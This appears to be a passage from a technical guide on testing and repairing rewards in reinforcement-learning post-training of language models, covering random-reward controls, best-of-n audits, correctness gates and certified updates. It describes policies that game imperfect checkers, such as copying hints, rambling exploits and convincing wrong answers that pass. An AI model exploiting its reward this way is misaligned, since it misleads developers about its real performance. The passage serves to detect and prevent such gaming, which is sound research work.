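In a separate experiment, they trained on the test problems using majority votes instead of true answers. Over 30 steps, the accuracy of a vote among 16 answers rose from 54.2% to 70.5% for Qwen on MATH-500, and from 73.6% to 88.4% for Llama on Operation. As in the earlier TTRL run on AIME 2024, some wrong votes must have become right. In the earlier runs on 32 problems, almost all the votes were wrong, so the policy can't have learned from the reward which answers were right, yet accuracy on other problems still rose.

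### The same coin flips, different checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared checkpoints saved while OLMo-2 7B was still learning from text. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on computer-generated arithmetic problems, giving rewards either for correct answers or by coin flip.

| Checkpoint | Mean change with correct rewards | Mean change with random rewards |
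| --- | --- | --- |
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| After 5 billion more tokens of higher-quality data | Not stated | +26.8 |

The last checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy, and four of its eight runs with random rewards finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. But later training didn't make the effect reliable. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the mean change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

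Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards provide no information about correctness. Replacing the answer checker with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged, because nothing in training depends on the checker. Accuracy can still rise on average, because random updates that cancel on average in parameter space need not have equal and opposite effects on accuracy. For example, a model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain over 80.

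They then trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, using 16 runs per combination. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints in each comparison, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't account for the whole difference.

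Another control replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of its 32 runs. Without the instruction, no evaluation in any run exceeded 23%. These gains therefore didn't require real questions or correct rewards. Training may have made the model more likely to use a way of answering it had already learned.

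### The random-reward control

A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't validate a reward. To estimate how much the reward contributed, a developer can repeat the training with random rewards and compare the final accuracies. Both runs should use the same starting checkpoint, prompts, algorithm and number of steps. The difference can be very unlike the headline gain:

| Model and test | Change with correct rewards | Change with random rewards | Difference |
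| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (Shao and colleagues) | +29.1 points | +21.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (Wu and colleagues) | +30.2 | +16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 (Wu and colleagues) | +6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B at the end of pre-training, arithmetic (Mao and colleagues) | +79.5 | +4.3 | 75.2 |

Correct rewards outperformed random rewards by about the same amount for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, even though Qwen2.5-7B's total gain from correct rewards was five times as large.

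There are two simple ways to randomise the rewards, and each has a drawback. Independent coin flips contain no information about correctness, but they change how many groups have identical rewards and therefore zero advantages in GRPO. A checker that accepts most answers produces many more of these groups than fair coin flips do. Shuffling the real rewards within each group preserves the group's set of advantages, so the same groups still have zero advantages. But the number of accepted answers in each group still depends on the checker, so some information about the prompts remains.

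The control also needs several seeds. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where half the random-reward runs succeeded, the standard error of the mean over eight runs is about 10 points. Reporting only the best run would overstate the usual effect of random rewards, and choosing that run requires the correctness labels that the control is meant to exclude.

If the real reward does no better than the random one, the rise in accuracy is not evidence that the reward tracks correctness. If the real reward does better, the information in it helped this policy over this number of training steps, but further training could still produce answers that the reward wrongly accepts.

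## How to test a reward under optimisation

A random-reward control shows whether a reward helped over the steps already run. To find out whether it will keep helping, a developer has to apply more pressure and check the answers against labels that the reward doesn't use. There are four useful tests:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n selection from the starting policy, with n increasing | High-scoring wrong answers that the policy already gives about once in n attempts | Answers that only a trained policy would give |
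| A short pilot run on the reward | Errors that training finds and reinforces quickly | Slower failures |
| Fresh correctness labels at each checkpoint | Falling correctness and a growing share of accepted errors | Errors still too rare to appear in the sample |
| Labels for the highest-scored answers | Rare errors with very high scores | Errors that score no higher than right answers |

### Best-of-n selection

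For each prompt, the developer samples a long list of answers and finds the highest-scoring one among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and so on. Only these picks need to be labelled correct or incorrect, so each prompt needs at most one label per sample size. The share of correct picks should rise and then level off. If it falls, the highest-scoring answers are correct less often than those scoring just below them.

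The earlier three-answer example shows how large n may have to be. Right answers started at 40% and scored 0.8, while polished wrong answers started at 0.1% and scored 1.0. The pick is right if the sample contains at least one right answer and no polished wrong ones, which has probability $0.999^n - 0.599^n$.

| n | Correct picks | Upper limit on KL from the starting policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0 |
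| 4 | 86.7% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 98.4% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 93.8% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 77.4% | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 35.9% | 5.93 |

The last column is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a standard upper bound on how far, in KL, best-of-n selection can move the distribution of answers. In the same example, reweighting had lowered correctness to 12% at a KL of 5.84. Someone who stopped testing at n = 16 would have approved this reward.

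In practice, some scorers have passed at a single n and then failed in training. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe, for example, gained 12.1 points at best-of-16 but later collapsed as a reward. So a falling curve is a good reason to reject a reward, but a rising one is only weak evidence for it. The test is even less informative for a pass-or-fail reward, because selection then picks at random among the accepted answers. On any one prompt, a larger n can reveal at most the share of accepted answers that are right.

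### A pilot run and fresh labels

A pilot run can produce errors that no sample from the starting policy contains, because the policy changes during training. A short pilot can still miss a failure. Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run still looked sound at step 30, and in one of the small artificial policies that Moya and colleagues trained, correctness rose before it fell. It makes sense to continue the pilot until its KL divergence from the starting policy is at least as large as the main run is likely to reach, however many steps that takes. Removing the drift penalty gets there sooner but also changes the path of training, so a failure in such a pilot means only that the main run might fail too.

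The labelled answers have to come from the current checkpoint, since older answers came from an older policy. If a pass-or-fail checker almost never rejects right answers, only accepted answers need labels. Correctness is then the acceptance rate, which is in the training log, times the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, suppose the checker accepts 80% of answers, and 20% of a labelled sample of 200 accepted answers, each to a different prompt, are wrong. Correctness is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, with a margin of about 4.4 points. If the checker does reject right answers, some rejected answers need labels too.

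### Why the highest-scored answers deserve more labels

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is a convincing error. A uniform audit needs 2,995 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one. Now suppose that 80% of these errors score in the top 1% of all answers. Within that top slice their share is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.01} = 8\%,$$

so 36 labels give the same 95% chance. The developer still has to generate and score about 3,600 answers, but scoring usually costs far less than labelling.

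Checking the highest-scoring responses also finds the errors that matter most, because reweighting favours those responses. Responses should be ranked within each prompt, because the highest scores across all prompts may come from the easy ones.

This works poorly for pass-or-fail rewards, because every accepted answer gets the same top score. If the checker accepts 40% of answers, auditing only those reduces the number of labels needed from 2,995 to about 1,200. A developer can narrow the search further by labelling accepted answers that a different checker rejects, or those whose probability has risen most since training began.

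A targeted sample exaggerates the overall error rate unless the calculation corrects for the targeting. If the audit covers every answer in the top 1% and a random 2% of the rest, each error found in the rest should count as 50 errors.

### Readings that should stop a run

The clearest reason to stop training is that the reward is rising while correctness falls. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs that broke, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises responding to this pattern by checking each component of the reward separately and auditing the policy's behaviour.

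Other readings justify a pause or a stop:

| Reading | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Average reward rises and audited correctness falls by more than the noise | Stop |
| The whole interval for within-group J lies at or below 0, or for within-group AUROC at or below 0.5 | Stop |
| Average reward exceeds the highest score seen on any right answer | Pause and label the top-scored answers |
| The wrong share of accepted answers grows while correctness is still rising | Pause and find out what the errors have in common |
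| Majority votes become less accurate | Pause and add true labels |

The last reading comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads*, in which the accuracy of majority votes declined steadily before the policy's performance dropped sharply.

Small audits can't support these decisions. Verma reports that the ranking from an evaluation on 36 samples changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500. If about half the answers are right and there are 100 independent answers at each of two checkpoints, correctness has to fall by 14 points before a 95% interval for the change excludes zero. With 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, a fall of 4.4 points is enough.

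Checking often also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent checks has a 2.5% chance of falsely signalling a fall, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A sensible rule is to pause at the first bad reading, label a new batch from the same checkpoint, and stop if the second batch also shows a fall. Training can then restart from the last checkpoint that passed, with a repaired reward.

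### Paying bonuses only for right answers

Many rewards add bonuses for format, tool use or style to the score for correctness. If a right answer is worth 1 and the bonuses total 1.5, a wrong answer with every bonus scores higher than a right answer with none. A correctness gate adds the bonuses only when the checker accepts the answer, so rejected answers score 0 and accepted ones score between 1 and 2.5. Verma recommends this kind of gating when a policy hacks a reward that combines several objectives.

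A gate relies on an accurate checker, because wrong answers that the checker accepts receive the bonuses too. The gate also removes partial credit, so a prompt that the policy never answers correctly provides no signal.

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried a softer version, multiplying the probe's probability by the checker's score. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, because that is the highest score the checker gives one. After 100 steps the policy had not collapsed, and its first answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the checker alone. The test used 8,000 rollouts on 500 problems. Pooling all the rollouts makes the difference look significant, but an analysis with one rollout per problem gives a p-value of about 0.18.

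Even with the 0.1 limit, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. A right answer earns only 0.05 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.05, while a wrong answer with a probability near 1 earns almost 0.1. This should be rare with an accurate probe. A separate problem arises in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones, so the probe alone would determine the update for that group. Yeung and Ramaswamy used RLOO, which in its usual form has no such division, so their result may not carry over to GRPO.

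They also kept the checker as the reward and used the probe only to choose which four of every eight rollouts to use in the update. The resulting policy gave about half as many answers per response (0.91 on average, down from 1.83). Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but this gain was again not significant.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues change the update itself. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate p, which is the direction that ordinary training follows. Let h be the gradient of the probability that the policy gives an accepted error. Audits of accepted answers show which ones are errors, and so make it possible to estimate h. The corrected direction is

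$$g - \lambda h_\perp, \qquad h_\perp = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g,$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting h itself would push against accepted errors, but it could also push against right answers that share their features. In one of the artificial tests, this simpler correction at first lowered the probability of both. Removing the part of h that lies along g before subtracting leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged to first order. Since every accepted answer is either right or an error, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to right answers.

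The theorem says that accepted errors become rarer and right answers more common, at the current policy, whenever

$$\lambda\,\|h_\perp\|^2 > g\cdot h.$$

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase accepted errors. The proof assumes that the checker accepts every right answer, that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce, and that training follows exact gradients. A second result limits q, the wrong share of accepted answers, over a whole period of training:

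$$q(t) \le L + \big(q(0) - L\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad L = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}.$$

D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction stays. The bound approaches L as training continues, and doubling λ halves L if D and κ don't change.

Auditing every accepted answer is unrealistic, but partial audits can work if the estimated direction still opposes the errors. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting each error found four times makes the estimate of h correct on average. This argument requires every accepted answer to have some chance of being audited, so auditing only the top-scored answers isn't enough. Very small chances are also a problem, because a few heavily weighted errors then dominate the estimate.

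Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit task described earlier:

| Training method | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | A quarter | 95.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 97.2% |

The result with a quarter of the audits is more useful, since a developer who could label every accepted answer could train on the labels. It is also a favourable case, because the main error was copying a hint, and auditing one copied hint helps to suppress the same behaviour on every other prompt. Audits would probably generalise much less to unrelated programming bugs that pass a weak test suite.

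If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Wrong audit labels also weaken the correction.

### Choosing which prompts to label

When the reward is a majority vote, labels are most valuable where the vote sends training in the wrong direction. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures this with the corrective advantage gap, $\|A - \tilde A\|$, where A lists the advantages that the true answer would give to a group of rollouts and $\tilde A$ lists those from the vote. For a group of eight:

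| Rollouts in the group | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer is right | 0 |
| Five share one wrong answer, three give other wrong answers | 2.83 |
| Five share one wrong answer, two are right, one gives another wrong answer | 5.28 |
| All eight share the same wrong answer | 0 |

A label helps most in the third group, where the vote penalises right answers that training could have reinforced. In the second group, it only prevents a harmful update. In the last group, it changes nothing because every advantage is zero with either reward, so this method can't correct a policy that has already settled on a wrong answer to a prompt.

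Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts the gap before obtaining any labels. One small classifier estimates whether each vote is right, using the model's hidden states, the lengths of the responses and how the answers are distributed. A second estimates how many minority answers are right, which determines the gap. CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right, obtains labels for the prompts with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest.

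The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models for two passes through a mathematics dataset, with labels for up to 20% of prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Labels used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| None, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
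| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the prompts was no better than labelling none. CARE recovered 55% to 88% of the difference between votes and full labels, and with a 40% budget it matched full labelling on the smallest model.

CARE even beat selection by the true gap, which it only tries to predict. This is probably because the other methods kept training on every unlabelled vote, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped the votes it rated least reliable. The other methods improved when the researchers removed their unlabelled prompts, so part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding bad rewards rather than getting better labels. The paper's stated goal is also the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run. A run that later collapses can still do well by that standard, and finding the best checkpoint requires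 additional labels.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

These repairs can improve training, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular run. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify the updates instead. Based on the checker's signals, a rule accepts each proposed update, sends it to a second checker or skips it. Labels are used only after all the decisions are final. The certificate should then show, with 95% confidence, that no more than a target share ρ of the accepted updates push the policy in the wrong direction.

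Let C be the share of updates accepted in the labelled sample, and R the share of those that were harmful. For a single rule fixed in advance, the bound on harm passes if

$$C(\rho - R) \ge \sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of labelled records and δ is 0.05. The paper reports a rule with C = 0.41 and R = 0.07. At its exact rates, the formula gives these requirements:

| Target for harmful updates | Labelled records needed |
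| --- | --- |
| 30% | 230 |
| 20% | 710 |
| 10% | 13,100 |
| 8% | 113,000 |

The number grows quickly because it depends on the square of the gap between the target and the actual rate. The paper lists 512 calibration questions. With 512 records, this rule couldn't meet the 8% target even if none of its accepted updates were harmful. The successes the paper reports at that target must therefore come from many more records or from a different test.

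The formula is also cruder than necessary. If the updates are independent, an ordinary binomial calculation on the accepted ones would require roughly 4,000 records for the 8% target.

Stricter targets also leave fewer updates to learn from. When Hu and colleagues tightened the target from 10% to 6%, the share of updates accepted fell from 50% to 30%, and the number of repetitions that met every constraint fell from all 60 to 54. At the 8% target, the policy reached 74.1% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 70.5% for training that accepted every update.

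A valid certificate stops applying when the policy changes, because the new rollouts come from a different distribution. Each new certificate needs fresh labels, and the allowed 5% chance of error has to be split among all the certificates. Splitting it equally across ten stages would require about 56% more records per stage than a single certificate needs, or nearly 16 times as many in total. A certificate also limits only the share of accepted updates that point the wrong way. A small share of harmful updates could still add up if they all reinforce the same trick.

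### What a pilot can't rule out

Suppose a wrong answer initially makes up one in a million of a model's outputs, and its odds double every 20 training steps. After a 100-step pilot, it makes up about one output in 31,000, which is too few for an ordinary audit to find. Its share reaches 3% at step 300 and about half at step 400. These numbers are invented, but the run on logic problems described earlier followed a similar course.

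A pilot on a small model may also reveal different failures from those a larger model would show. Yeung and Ramaswamy's larger model, for example, might never find the rambling exploit that their small one used. A larger model could equally find an exploit that the small one cannot carry out, so the last pilot before a long run should use the model that the developer intends to train.

New prompts are a separate risk. If 100 randomly chosen prompts show no exploit, as many as 3% of prompts from the same source could still allow one, at 95% confidence. The share could be much higher for prompts from another source. Hu and colleagues took a rule for accepting updates that had been certified on one set of arithmetic word problems, with a target of 8% harmful updates among those accepted. When they applied it to another set, 10.7% of the accepted updates were harmful. Recalibrating the rule on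 200 problems from the new set lowered the figure to 7.4%.
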